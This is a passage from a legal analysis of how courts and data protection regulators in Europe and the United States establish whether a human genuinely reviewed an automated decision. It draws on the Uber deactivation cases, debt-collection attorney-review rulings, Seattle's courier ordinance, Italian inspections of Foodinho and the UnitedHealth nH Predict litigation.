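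Later descriptions often treat this failure of explanation as a finding about what the employees did. The London barristers' chambers Fountain Court writes that the court found the reviews, on the facts, to be little more than symbolic. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records that they were "only a symbolic act". But as far as the court knew, employees in Kraków could have read every file. The ruling is good authority for how much a company has to explain, but it does not prove that Uber's reviewers did nothing.

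### From human review to an explanation of the software

The court's finding on human review also determined which drivers had a right to learn how the software worked. According to Metikoš's case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the court limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Three drivers therefore had that right, but the driver whom Uber had interviewed did not.

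Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. He notes that the Austrian data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. The Amsterdam approach gives companies another reason to claim human review, because if they can prove it, they avoid both the prohibition in Article 22 and the duty to explain their software.

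The court ordered Uber to disclose, at an aggregate level, the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court said that protecting those secrets did not justify withholding everything, since Uber could give a partial explanation.

Six months later, the district court considered whether Uber had complied, based on what the company had sent the drivers since the appeal. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the court ruled against Uber on 5 October 2023 in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The penalties had reached €584,000, or 146 days at €4,000 a day. The court refused to cap them, so they would keep growing until Uber complied. A third driver lost because Uber had sufficiently explained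 why its software had flagged the account.

According to ADCU, Uber had sent the two drivers more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the logic of the software. Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge rejected this argument and wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business and revenue model.

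More detail about the reviewers might have helped Uber in the appeal, when the court wanted to know what they had done. It could no longer help by October, because the court of appeal had already treated the decisions as solely automated and ordered Uber to explain the software. An organisation with evidence of human review should produce it before the court decides whether the decision was solely automated.

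### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch regulator's case began with a different group of drivers. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The EDPB puts the number of complainants at 171. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam, and it worked with the CNIL throughout.

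CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the complaint also concerned poor information for drivers and transfers of data outside the EU. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the transfers. It decided the automated deactivations case on 17 August 2026 and published the decision on 21 August. The EDPB's notice followed in October. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the €824,990,000 fine is the second-largest under European privacy law.

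The decision covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. When Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud, they temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives the examples of taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips that the driver did not intend to complete. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation. According to the CNIL's summary of the decision, these deactivations were automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

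In the 2023 ruling, by contrast, the court had to assess a review that Uber said had taken place. If nobody takes part before an account closes, a regulator does not need to ask whether reviewers had enough time or felt free to disagree. It could prove its case from the system's design, for example by showing that a fraud signal triggered the block directly. Neither the EDPB nor the CNIL sets out the evidence behind the finding, although the CNIL mentions checks and a joint analysis of their results.

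Uber itself had described such a design to the district court in 2021, when it explained its temporary blocks for suspected fraud. Drivers had contact with an employee only after the block had taken effect, so that contact could not count as human involvement in the decision to block them.

The court and the regulator nevertheless reached opposite conclusions about these blocks because they disagreed about the consequences. The court saw no lasting effect, while the regulator considered the effect significant because, as PPC Land reports, drivers earned nothing from the platform while they were deactivated. The best evidence on this point would be how long the blocks lasted and how much drivers lost, since a block that ends after a ten-minute call affects a driver far less than one that lasts a week because nobody answers. In 2021, the court had only Uber's explanation to rely on.

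The Amsterdam cases and the fine therefore overlap only in part:

| Type of deactivation | Amsterdam courts, 2021–2023 | Dutch regulator, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, suspected fraud | Automated, but without a significant effect (March 2021) | Prohibited automated decision |
| Permanent, suspected fraud | Human review accepted in March 2021; not shown for three of four drivers in 2023 | Not among the violations in the published summaries |
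| Temporary, low ratings | Not at issue | Prohibited automated decision |
| Permanent, low ratings | Not at issue | Prohibited automated decision; Uber denies automating it |

The two-person rule belongs in the second row. Even if Uber could now prove that two employees carefully examined every permanent fraud deactivation, that would not rebut the regulator's findings about temporary blocks and low ratings. The fine also does not confirm that the Kraków team's reviews were a sham, since the published summaries do not mention that team.

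### Uber's reply and its appeal

Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and considered the fine disproportionate. The company said its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions, Sterling reports. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and were not made permanent without human review. It also denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the regulator's finding about low ratings.

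Other evidence casts some doubt on how well drivers could dispute a suspension. According to the OECD, the Dutch contact point for its guidelines on responsible business found in May 2025 that Uber's deactivation practices lacked transparency and effective ways to complain. The finding is non-binding, and the contact point did not decide whether Uber had broken Article 22.

Press reports of Uber's position on permanent deactivations differ slightly. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber told DutchNews that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. "No longer" implies that it once did, whereas Reuters reported that it never had. The wording may be a journalist's paraphrase, so it is a poor basis for calling this an admission, but it is a good reason to ask Uber when its process changed and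 what it was before. The EDPB states that Uber has stopped the violations.

Uber argued that the fine was disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. The Next Web notes that the regulator has not published the total number of automated suspensions. The regulator said it had calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so a small number of affected drivers would not necessarily mean a small fine.

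No court has yet made a final decision on Uber's appeal. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

The appeal could depend on different evidence for each type of deactivation. Uber can hardly deny that software imposed the temporary blocks for suspected fraud, at least if they worked as it described in 2021, so it would do better to argue that they were short and did little harm. For permanent deactivations over low ratings, Uber disputes that no human took part. Its own figure is 126 drivers in a year, few enough that it could produce every file and show who reviewed it, when, and what information that person used.

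## Who must prove it in American courts

American law has no general counterpart to the accountability principle, so the starting point depends on who claims to have done the review. If a government agency says that an official considered a file, courts assume she did unless the challenger produces strong evidence that she didn't. If a law firm sends a debtor a letter in a lawyer's name, courts can treat the name as a statement that a lawyer took part, and hold the firm liable if no lawyer really did.

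A debtor challenging a law firm and a person challenging an agency both formally carry the burden of proof. But the debtor can question the lawyer under oath and obtain the firm's computer records, whereas the person challenging an agency can seldom question the official.

### Why courts rarely question officials

Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials did their duty properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. According to *When Government Gets it Right* (2025), a paper from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), the presumption shields an agency from inquiries into its procedures, the completeness of its record and the motives of its staff. In a dispute between private parties, a court might need extensive factfinding to establish the same things. If the tenant's benefit came from an American agency, the agency could answer her with the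 log entry marked "confirmed", and the court would probably begin by assuming that the officer had read the file.

The related rule against questioning officials comes from Morgan, a dispute that the Supreme Court considered four times between 1936 and 1941. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates for businesses that traded animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The businesses complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In 1936 the Court held that such an order would be invalid, because "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the decision-maker had to consider it.

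That would be a strong rule against sham review if people could prove that an official had broken it. By the time the case returned in 1938, the Secretary had testified that he had only dipped into the bulky record, though he had read the traders' briefs. The Court overturned his order on another ground, that the traders had no fair chance to learn and answer the government's case. It added that judges should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. By 1941 the traders' lawyers had questioned him at length about how he had studied the record for a later order, and the Court said this should never have happened. It compared him to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about how he reached a judgment.

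An American official must therefore consider the evidence, but a person who suspects that he didn't usually cannot ask him.

The Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) limited this protection. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a highway through a park in Memphis, which the law allowed only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. He had made no formal findings. When local people sued, the government produced affidavits, written for the lawsuit, to show that he had made the decision himself and on good grounds. The lower courts accepted these and refused to let the challengers question a former highway administrator who had taken part in the decision.

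The Supreme Court agreed that the decision was entitled to a presumption of regularity, but still required a "thorough, probing, in-depth review". It rejected the affidavits as explanations made up after the event and sent the case back for the trial court to examine the record the Secretary had before him when he decided. If that record did not explain the decision, the trial court could require officials to testify. If the Secretary had made formal findings at the time, the challengers would have needed a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before officials could be required to testify.

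An agency that records its reviewers' reasons as they decide therefore has evidence of the review, and its reviewers are better protected from questioning. An agency that stores only a click is more exposed. The click dates from the time of the decision but doesn't record the reviewer's reasons, and a statement written by the agency's lawyers a year later is a poor substitute for them.

The presumption can also protect a second review that reaches the same result as the first. In *Daly v. Volpe* (1975), a trial court had ordered officials to prepare a new environmental study for a road. The new study recommended the old route, and opponents argued that it must have been an empty exercise. The Ninth Circuit assumed that the study was "not a sham", since nobody had shown that the officials had acted irregularly and in bad faith. A court would likewise presume that a human review was genuine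 if the challenger's only evidence was that the reviewer had confirmed the software's result.

### Fifty cases in a day

The evidence was stronger in the case of Marwan Albathani, a Lebanese Christian who sought asylum because he feared the armed group Hezbollah. An immigration judge did not believe him, and he appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals, the administrative body that reviews such decisions. On 9 April 2002 a single member of the board rejected the appeal with a standard sentence affirming the result "without opinion".

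The regulation required the member to determine that the result was correct and any errors were harmless, but it forbade further explanation, so the order would have looked the same even if the member had never opened the file.

Groups supporting Albathani cited a newspaper report that this member had decided over 50 cases on 31 October 2002, or one every ten minutes of a nine-hour day. They also argued that board members who wanted to keep their jobs might have felt pressure to clear the backlog, because the Attorney General had proposed in February 2002 to cut the board from 23 members to 11.

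In *Albathani v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2003), Judge Lynch of the First Circuit called this the more serious of the two arguments against the procedure, because mistakes in asylum cases can be fatal. The judges had reviewed the hearing record themselves and found that it "could not be reviewed in ten minutes", in the opinion's corrected wording. They still refused to infer "from these numbers alone" that the required review was not taking place. Lynch noted that courts also decide some appeals in one line to manage their workload.

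She never used the phrase "presumption of regularity", but her reasoning works in much the same way. Other appeal courts also upheld the board's shortened procedure, though not always on this point. In *Khattak v. Ashcroft* (2003), for example, the Fourth Circuit rejected the argument that the new rules applied retroactively.

A weakness in Albathani's evidence makes the ruling narrower than it first appears. The day with over 50 decisions came almost seven months after the board member had rejected his appeal, so it showed how fast that member could work, but not how long anyone had spent on his file. Lynch added that evidence of "systemic violation" would have made it a different case. Records showing that board members routinely affirmed decisions without opening the files might have been enough. The ruling does not settle how a court should treat a log showing that a reviewer opened the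 claimant's own file for ten seconds.

Neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Albathani a right to an administrative appeal. The appeal existed only because the Attorney General had created it by regulation. A claimant with a statutory right to have an official reconsider her case might persuade a court to examine that review more closely.

But even proof that nobody had read the file might not have helped him. The court itself examined the immigration judge's decision, found enough support for it, and held that any failure by the board member would have been harmless. An agency whose software reached a defensible result could make the same argument. European law is more favourable to the claimant, because a solely automated decision can breach Article 22 even if the outcome was right.

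### What a lawyer's name implies

The other line of cases comes from the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which prohibits debt collectors from making false or misleading statements, including falsely implying that a communication comes from an attorney. Courts judge letters from the viewpoint of the "least sophisticated debtor", so that the law protects gullible people as well as shrewd ones.

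The leading case, Clomon v. Jackson (1993), began with a debt of $9.42 to a magazine publisher. A collection agency sent about a million letters a year for the publisher, on a lawyer's letterhead with a copy of his signature. The lawyer had approved the form letter and the computerised procedure for producing it, but he did not look at the debtors' files or decide who should get a letter. The appeals court held that his signature falsely implied he had formed an opinion about how to handle the debtor's case.

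A later court explained that collectors want a lawyer's name on the letter because a debtor who receives it "knows the price of poker has just gone up". If a collector wants that effect, a lawyer should have done the work the letter implies.

In Nielsen v. Dickerson (2002), a lawyer's firm used computers to check debtors' data for bankruptcies and other problems. The lawyer then looked at nearly all the printouts of the data, perhaps for a few seconds each, before his letters went out. The appeal court still found a violation and considered his review a "veneer" of compliance, because he was checking for gaps and typing errors in what the creditor had sent him and did not assess for himself whether anyone owed the money.

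Nielsen closely resembles a case about human review of an algorithm's output, because software selected and checked the cases and a qualified person approved the results without the information to disagree on anything important. In Miller, another collection case, a New York judge held after a 2009 trial that a lawyer who saw only the equivalent of the debtor's "name, rank, and serial number" could not form a professional judgment. The lawyer had to look at documents such as the credit card agreement himself, rather than rely on someone else's review. An officer reviewing an automated decision has much the same problem if he sees only a name, a red score and two buttons.

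### Four seconds in New Jersey

In *Bock v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, Judge McNulty (2014) had unusually precise evidence of how a lawyer worked. The law firm was suing Daniel Bock on behalf of Midland Funding, which had bought his credit card debt of about $8,000 from a bank. Software and support staff had checked his details repeatedly, filled in a standard complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) and put it in an electronic queue.

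Ralph Gulko was the only lawyer who approved such complaints for the New Jersey courts. One of his screens showed the complaint, and the other showed a summary of the data with any warnings from earlier checks. If the two matched and nothing looked unusual, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his electronic signature. He averaged 300 to 400 complaints a day.

Computer records showed that Bock's file had been open for four seconds on 20 October 2011. Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected ten. The rejections showed that he did not approve everything he saw, but they did not help the firm, because the question was what he had done with Bock's complaint.

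McNulty held that a lawyer who signs a complaint implies that he has drafted it or read it carefully, and has made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it. He thought four seconds left no time for any inquiry. He also relied on evidence that nobody at the firm had seen Bock's card agreement or the contract by which Midland had supposedly bought the debt, although the complaint's first allegation was that Midland owned it. McNulty wrote that the four seconds might have counted for less if Gulko had learned the contents of those documents some other way.

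Reviewers of automated decisions may sometimes be able to give that kind of explanation. A benefits officer who spoke to the tenant on Monday might need only a few seconds to confirm or reject the flag on Tuesday, but she would need evidence of the conversation.

Bock won without a trial because both sides agreed on almost all the facts. When the firm appealed, two federal consumer regulators supported him. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015) quotes their argument that four seconds was not enough "under any conceivable standard".

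The appeal court never decided that question. In 2016, while the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that a person cannot sue in federal court over a breach of a statute without having suffered a concrete injury. The appeal court therefore set the judgment aside in July and told McNulty to examine whether Bock had suffered such an injury. McNulty (2017), in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that Bock had and decided to restore the judgment. The two sides had agreed on damages of $1,000, the most the statute allows without proof of actual loss. The ruling on what a four-second review proves remains one trial judge's view, though other courts' decisions support its reasoning.

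Bock had far better evidence than Albathani. He had the review time for his own file, a sworn statement from the reviewer, and the firm's admission that nobody had read the important documents, while Albathani had only an average review time from a different day. The outcomes may also have differed partly because American judges trust officials and distrust debt collectors.

A large caseload may not be enough evidence against a private firm either. McNulty mentions a Maryland case in which one lawyer was counsel of record in about 11,668 other collection cases. The judge dismissed the claim because it contained too little about what the lawyer had done and how his firm reviewed its cases. A claimant who starts with an average, like the policyholders who sued the health insurer Cigna, therefore has good reason to seek the record of her own case.

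A person challenging an automated decision is more likely to get evidence about human review from a company than from an agency. Litigants can normally use discovery to demand a company's logs and question its staff, as in the dispute over the insurer UnitedHealth's software. But the Morgan and Overton Park decisions protect most agency officials from the same questions.

### How the Weltman firm won

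The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) brought its own cases about lawyers' involvement. It accused the Georgia firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates of using automation and support staff to produce lawsuits with little real review by lawyers. In 2015 a federal court refused to dismiss the case. Judge Nugent (2018), in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A*, cites that ruling among those that treated lawyers as sufficiently involved if they reviewed the debtor's file or exercised professional judgment about the individual debt. The Hanna case settled, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

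The case against the Ohio firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis did go to trial, and the firm won despite admitting that its lawyers did not review each account before a first demand letter went out. The lawyers formed no professional judgment about whether the debt was valid or whether to send the letter. The firm sent 4.2 million of these letters between July 2011 and October 2017, under its own name and the words "Attorneys at Law".

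Nugent required the Bureau to prove that the lawyers were not meaningfully involved, and he considered their role in the whole debt collection process. The firm's witnesses explained in detail what the lawyers did before any letter went out. The lawyers investigated new clients, obtained warranties that the debts were valid, and examined samples of the clients' documents. They checked how clients calculated interest and whether debts were too old to enforce. They also wrote the letters and set the criteria that outside companies used to remove people who should not receive one. The firm had hundreds of written policies and audited whether its staff followed them.

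Nugent also considered that no individual lawyer had signed the letters, and that they did not mention a lawsuit or state that a lawyer had reviewed the account. A lawyer did have to review a person's account before the firm sued them. Richard Cordray, who headed the Bureau when it sued the firm, had earlier approved very similar letters as Ohio attorney general, when the firm collected debts for the state.

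The Bureau's evidence about debtors did not convince Nugent. Its expert had surveyed 634 people in three groups. Of those who saw the firm's letter, 40% thought a lawyer had reviewed the account, compared with 20% when the letter described the firm as offering "collection services" and 13% when it used only the initials WW&R. He did not find the expert credible, and objected that the survey never asked what people meant by "reviewed". The firm had also handed over more than a million recorded phone calls with consumers, but the Bureau cited none of them to show that anyone had been confused or harmed.

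The expert's own testimony may have helped the firm, because he said much the same about himself as the firm was saying about its lawyers. He had delegated the survey's interviews, recruitment and programming to others, but insisted that he had been "meaningfully involved" because they had worked under his guidance.

The CFPB's *Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A* page records that an advisory jury, whose answers did not bind the judge, found the letter misleading but also found that the Bureau had not proved that the lawyers lacked meaningful involvement. Nugent accepted only the second finding. He reasoned that the Bureau's whole argument that the letters were misleading depended on the lawyers' lack of involvement, so it failed if they had been involved. He held that the Bureau would have lost anyway, because it had not shown that the lawyers' name affected anyone's decision to pay.

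Weltman is hard to reconcile with Clomon, where a lawyer had also approved the letter and the procedure. One difference is that the lawyer in Clomon appeared to have signed each letter himself, whereas Weltman's letters carried only the firm's name. But Nugent also asked an easier question, since it is much simpler to prove that lawyers supervised a process than that one of them considered a particular debtor.

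A company that uses an algorithm could collect evidence like Weltman's. A lender, for example, could show that its credit experts chose the criteria, tested samples and audited the results. This would be good evidence that experts oversee the lender's decisions, but it would not prove that anyone had reviewed a particular application. The ICO would not count such design work as human involvement.

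Under these cases, a company's liability therefore depends heavily on the wording of its letters. The debt collection statute penalizes giving the false impression that a human review took place, but it does not give anyone a right to one, so a collector can avoid liability by not creating that impression. In Europe, a company that stopped claiming human review would bring its decisions within Article 22.

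But a disclaimer may not be enough. In Lesher (2011), a law firm's letter had a notice on the back saying that no lawyer had reviewed the account. A federal appeals court held that the notice was ineffective because the front of the letter suggested that a lawyer had.

The statute covers only debt collectors, but the Bureau also sued Weltman under a broader law against deceptive practices in consumer finance. A lender could face a similar claim if it wrote "our underwriters have reviewed your application" when none had. The Bureau or the applicant would still have to show that the false statement mattered, for example because it kept people from asking the lender to reconsider.

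### Seattle's rule for couriers

A legislature can avoid much of this by stating who has to prove what. Seattle did so in its App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance of August 2023, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The ordinance covers companies with at least 250 app-based workers worldwide, including Uber Eats and the grocery service Instacart, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle’s App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. It does not cover Uber's taxi-style rides, so drivers like those in the Amsterdam cases would have to rely on other laws.

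Seattle's code (section 8.40.050) normally requires a company to conduct a "fair and objective investigation", thorough enough to justify the decision, before closing a courier's account. The company must also "demonstrate by a preponderance of the evidence" that the courier broke its rules, which is the usual "more likely than not" standard. Judge Clifton (2026) reprints these requirements in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle*.

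The company therefore has to prove the courier's misconduct. A description of a two-person rule was enough for the Amsterdam district court in 2021, but in Seattle the company would also need evidence that this courier had, for instance, kept a customer's order.

The section never mentions a human reviewer, and the burden of proof it explicitly sets covers only whether the courier broke the rules. A courier who argues that the investigation was a formality may still have to prove it, although a company that did no real investigation would probably find it harder to prove the violation.

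The rule on customer ratings leaves a similar gap. A company may not close an account "based solely" on a figure calculated from ratings. Clifton explains that it may close one if it also relies on something else, such as the comments customers left with their ratings. Software can analyse comments too, so a company could satisfy this rule without involving a person.

Suspected fraud, the main issue in the Uber cases, can fall under an exception for "egregious misconduct", which the ordinance defines to include intentionally causing economic harm to a customer or the company. If a company alleges this, it may close the account first and investigate afterwards, normally within 14 days. That protects customers from a thief, but a courier could lose two weeks' income if the software wrongly flags them.

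In other cases the company must usually give 14 days' notice. The notice should state the reasons and include all the records that the company "relied on and considered", according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights (ABWDR) Ordinance* notice. This duty gives a courier evidence before she sues, whereas the tenant had only a letter. If the courier receives only a fraud score, she can argue that the company considered nothing else. Laws that also prescribe what a reviewer must record go further.

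Uber sued in December 2024, shortly before the ordinance took effect, and Instacart joined the case. They argued that the requirement to publish a deactivation policy "reasonably related" to safe and efficient operations was too vague and violated their freedom of speech. They did not challenge the burden of proof or the duty to investigate. The trial judge refused to block the ordinance.

On 4 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, upheld that refusal by two to one. Judge Clifton held that the ordinance regulates how companies close accounts, and that any effect on their speech is incidental. All three judges rejected the argument that the ordinance is too vague. Judge Bennett dissented in part because he thought the ordinance did compel speech, and wanted the trial judge to reconsider the request on that basis.

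The companies asked the court to reconsider the case, and the city opposed that request in June (Morse, 2026, *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*). Even if the companies eventually won on the speech argument, that would not necessarily invalidate the burden of proof, since a company can prove that a courier broke a rule without publishing its opinion of what makes deliveries safe.

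The March ruling did not apply the burden of proof to a specific deactivation. The city's labour office cannot enforce the ban on unwarranted deactivations until June 2027, but it can already enforce companies' duties to provide records and an internal way to challenge a decision. Companies have also had to report certain records to the city every quarter since July 2025, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* page. Couriers can sue without waiting for the city, so a company may first have to prove its case in a courier's lawsuit.

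## How regulators, courts and claimants obtain the evidence

Bock obtained the four-second log entry from the law firm's computers because he had sued. Other people who doubt that anyone reviewed their case can request some of the evidence themselves at little cost. To get the rest, they usually need a regulator, a lawsuit or an employee willing to talk.

### Requests that anyone can make

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply and usually cannot charge a fee. The tenant should ask for her fraud score and the data behind it, any notes on her file, and the log entries that show when staff opened it.

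Two rulings of the Court of Justice support such a request. In 2017 the Court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and an officer's notes on a benefit claim seem no different. In 2023, in a case about a Finnish bank, it held that people can find out when and why staff consulted their data, but usually not the employees' names. If the city's system records every time someone opens a file, and it shows that nobody opened the tenant's before her payments stopped, she has strong evidence that nobody reviewed her case. The city's answer proves little if the system doesn't keep these records.

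An access request covers only the tenant's own data, so it won't show her how many files the officer handled that day or what instructions the officer had. The city may also refuse to explain its software if it says that a person decided, a problem some of the Uber drivers faced with Uber.

Freedom of information law can fill part of this gap if the decision came from a public body. Anyone can ask a city for its instructions to officers, its contract with the software supplier, and the number of flags that officers reject. In Britain, a public body normally has 20 working days to answer, but a council can refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours of work. It can also withhold material that would help fraudsters or harm a supplier's commercial interests. A request for existing manuals and monthly totals is therefore more likely to succeed than one for every log entry. Even a reply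 that the city has no figures on rejected flags is useful, because the city could then hardly claim to have been monitoring its reviewers.

### What a regulator can demand

Under Article 58(1) of the GDPR, a data protection authority can order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its work. It can also carry out audits, obtain access to personal data, and, if it follows national procedural law, enter premises and examine equipment. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

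A complaint to the authority is free, but the authority decides how far to investigate. Its staff also have a duty of professional secrecy, so the complainant may see only the evidence that appears in the published decision. The published summaries of the Uber investigation, for example, include little of the evidence. The Italian authority, Garante Privacy, has published far more about its inspections of two food delivery companies.

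In June 2019 the Garante's inspectors spent two days at Deliveroo's Italian office. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021) describes how they looked up individual riders' orders, routes and messages directly in the company's systems. Deliveroo's privacy policy told riders that the app recorded their location "discontinuously" while they were online, but the inspectors learned that it did so every 12 seconds.

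Deliveroo's software let some riders book shifts earlier than others, depending on how reliably they turned up and how often they worked on weekend evenings. The company argued that its British parent controlled this profiling and that the profiling had no significant effect on riders. The authority replied that the privacy policy named the Italian company as a controller, and classed the processing under Article 22. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* entry lists a fine of €2.5 million for several violations, including a lack of the safeguards that Article 22(3) requires.

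The authority reached a similar conclusion about Foodinho, which runs Glovo's deliveries in Italy, after a two-day inspection in July 2019. According to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, software allocated orders to riders and scored them to set their priority in booking shifts. The authority accepted that the contract exception applied, but found no suitable way for riders to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. It fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021. The company's poor cooperation during the inquiry contributed to the amount, according to the privacy site PogoWasRight.

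A Milan court annulled the Foodinho order in 2022, but Italy's highest court overturned that judgment the following year. The order became final because Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court.

### How inspectors tested Foodinho's claim of human review

A second inquiry into Foodinho examined the company's claim that people made its decisions. It began after Sebastian Galassi, a rider, died in a road accident while delivering in Florence in October 2022, and newspapers reported that his account had been deactivated. Foodinho said that an employee had disabled the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had then sent Galassi an automatic message by mistake.

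Inspectors visited Foodinho on six days between December 2022 and July 2023. They watched staff use the live platform, exported database records and obtained the company's staff training slides. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records 6,369 deactivated accounts and 53,861 blocked ones in 2022. Foodinho acknowledged that its system imposed the blocks automatically, for instance when a rider's documents had expired. But it said that staff manually checked the data before deactivating an account, and it submitted an expert report as proof.

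The report was based on a search for deactivations linked to an email address in the format used by human operators. This search could find only deactivations that people had carried out, so it could not show whether the system had carried out others by itself.

The experts also argued that the workload was light enough for staff to handle. They had counted 3,768 deactivations between 1 March and 20 December 2022. The inspectors' figure for the whole year was nearly 40% higher per day. The authority added that a full assessment of the workload had to include the blocks, and staff had to check riders' documents before lifting some of them.

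In another part of the report, the experts used an average to show that people could have checked new riders' documents at the recorded speed. But the detailed data contained peaks well above the rate that the experts considered humanly possible. The experts also found 198 manual changes connected with riders' scores and shifts across Italy in seven days. The authority objected that these corrections did not show that a person had assigned the scores in the first place, and that there were far too few of them for a company with thousands of riders.

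The authority considered that some grounds for deactivation left staff nothing to decide. For example, the software inferred that a rider was using a bot if they had made bookings for shifts on different days less than a second apart. This reasoning is more debatable, because a reviewer could still ask the rider for an explanation or check whether the recorded times were wrong. Foodinho's procedure gave riders six days to respond before deactivation. Figures on how often a response had saved an account might have helped the company, but the authority found that Foodinho had offered no evidence that the manual check made a meaningful difference.

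The exported records also contradicted some of Foodinho's written answers. The company had said that it never deactivated riders for declining work, but operators had removed people from the platform and given the reason as "REASSIGNMENTS", meaning that the rider had refused or given up orders. It had also said that outside call centres only registered new riders and gave them live support, but call centre workers had deactivated many riders, and Foodinho could not show that anyone had given them instructions for this. A written information order alone might not have revealed either problem.

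Foodinho argued that the Spanish authority should handle the case because a Spanish company owned the platform, and that the Italian authority was repeating its 2019 inquiry. It also declined to say how many people could use the platform to see riders' data across national borders. The Italian authority rejected these objections and again found a breach of Article 22(3). However, it limited its finding on deactivations to certain grounds and did not conclude that every deactivation was automatic.

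The decision came two years after Galassi's death, and Eurofound reports that the fine this time was €5 million. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Foodinho said it would not contest the measures and would pay a reduced amount, so no court reviewed the authority's criticism of the expert report.

### Discovery in the UnitedHealth case

American claimants can obtain this kind of evidence from a company without a regulator's help. Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the families of two deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* allege that the insurer relied on the tool to deny coverage and overrode doctors' judgment.

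They also allege that UnitedHealth knew the model had a "90% error rate" (complaint quoted in Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). They base this figure on the share of denials reversed on appeal. They say staff had a target that tied the length of patients' stays to the tool's forecasts. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the rulings so far do not establish whether the allegations are true. Even if the reversal rate is correct, it covers only people who appealed. They may have had stronger cases than those who did not, so it is not an error rate for all denials.

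In 2025 Judge Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law displaced them, but he allowed the contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the cases about lawyers' letters, the claimants could sue over the company's own description of its review. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) connects this promise with the court's willingness to allow discovery about the tool.

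UnitedHealth then asked to divide discovery into two stages, with the first covering only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. If it had not, the company could have tried to end the lawsuit cheaply. But the plaintiffs would have had to argue about a few files without knowing how reviewers treated everyone else. Magistrate Judge Elkins refused the request in September, according to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025).

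The two sides still disagreed about particular documents. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, Elkins granted at least part of the plaintiffs' request in all seven categories they had listed. UnitedHealth had to produce its policies and training materials for nursing home claims, and documents about how nH Predict worked and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covered the pay, performance reviews and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations; the work of the company's AI review board; government investigations into the tool; and the savings UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth, the company behind the tool.

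The company wanted to exclude all records from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict. Elkins ordered some going back to 2017, because a change in training, incentives or denials after the company adopted the tool could be circumstantial evidence. A Senate report had already found that denials of such care had more than doubled.

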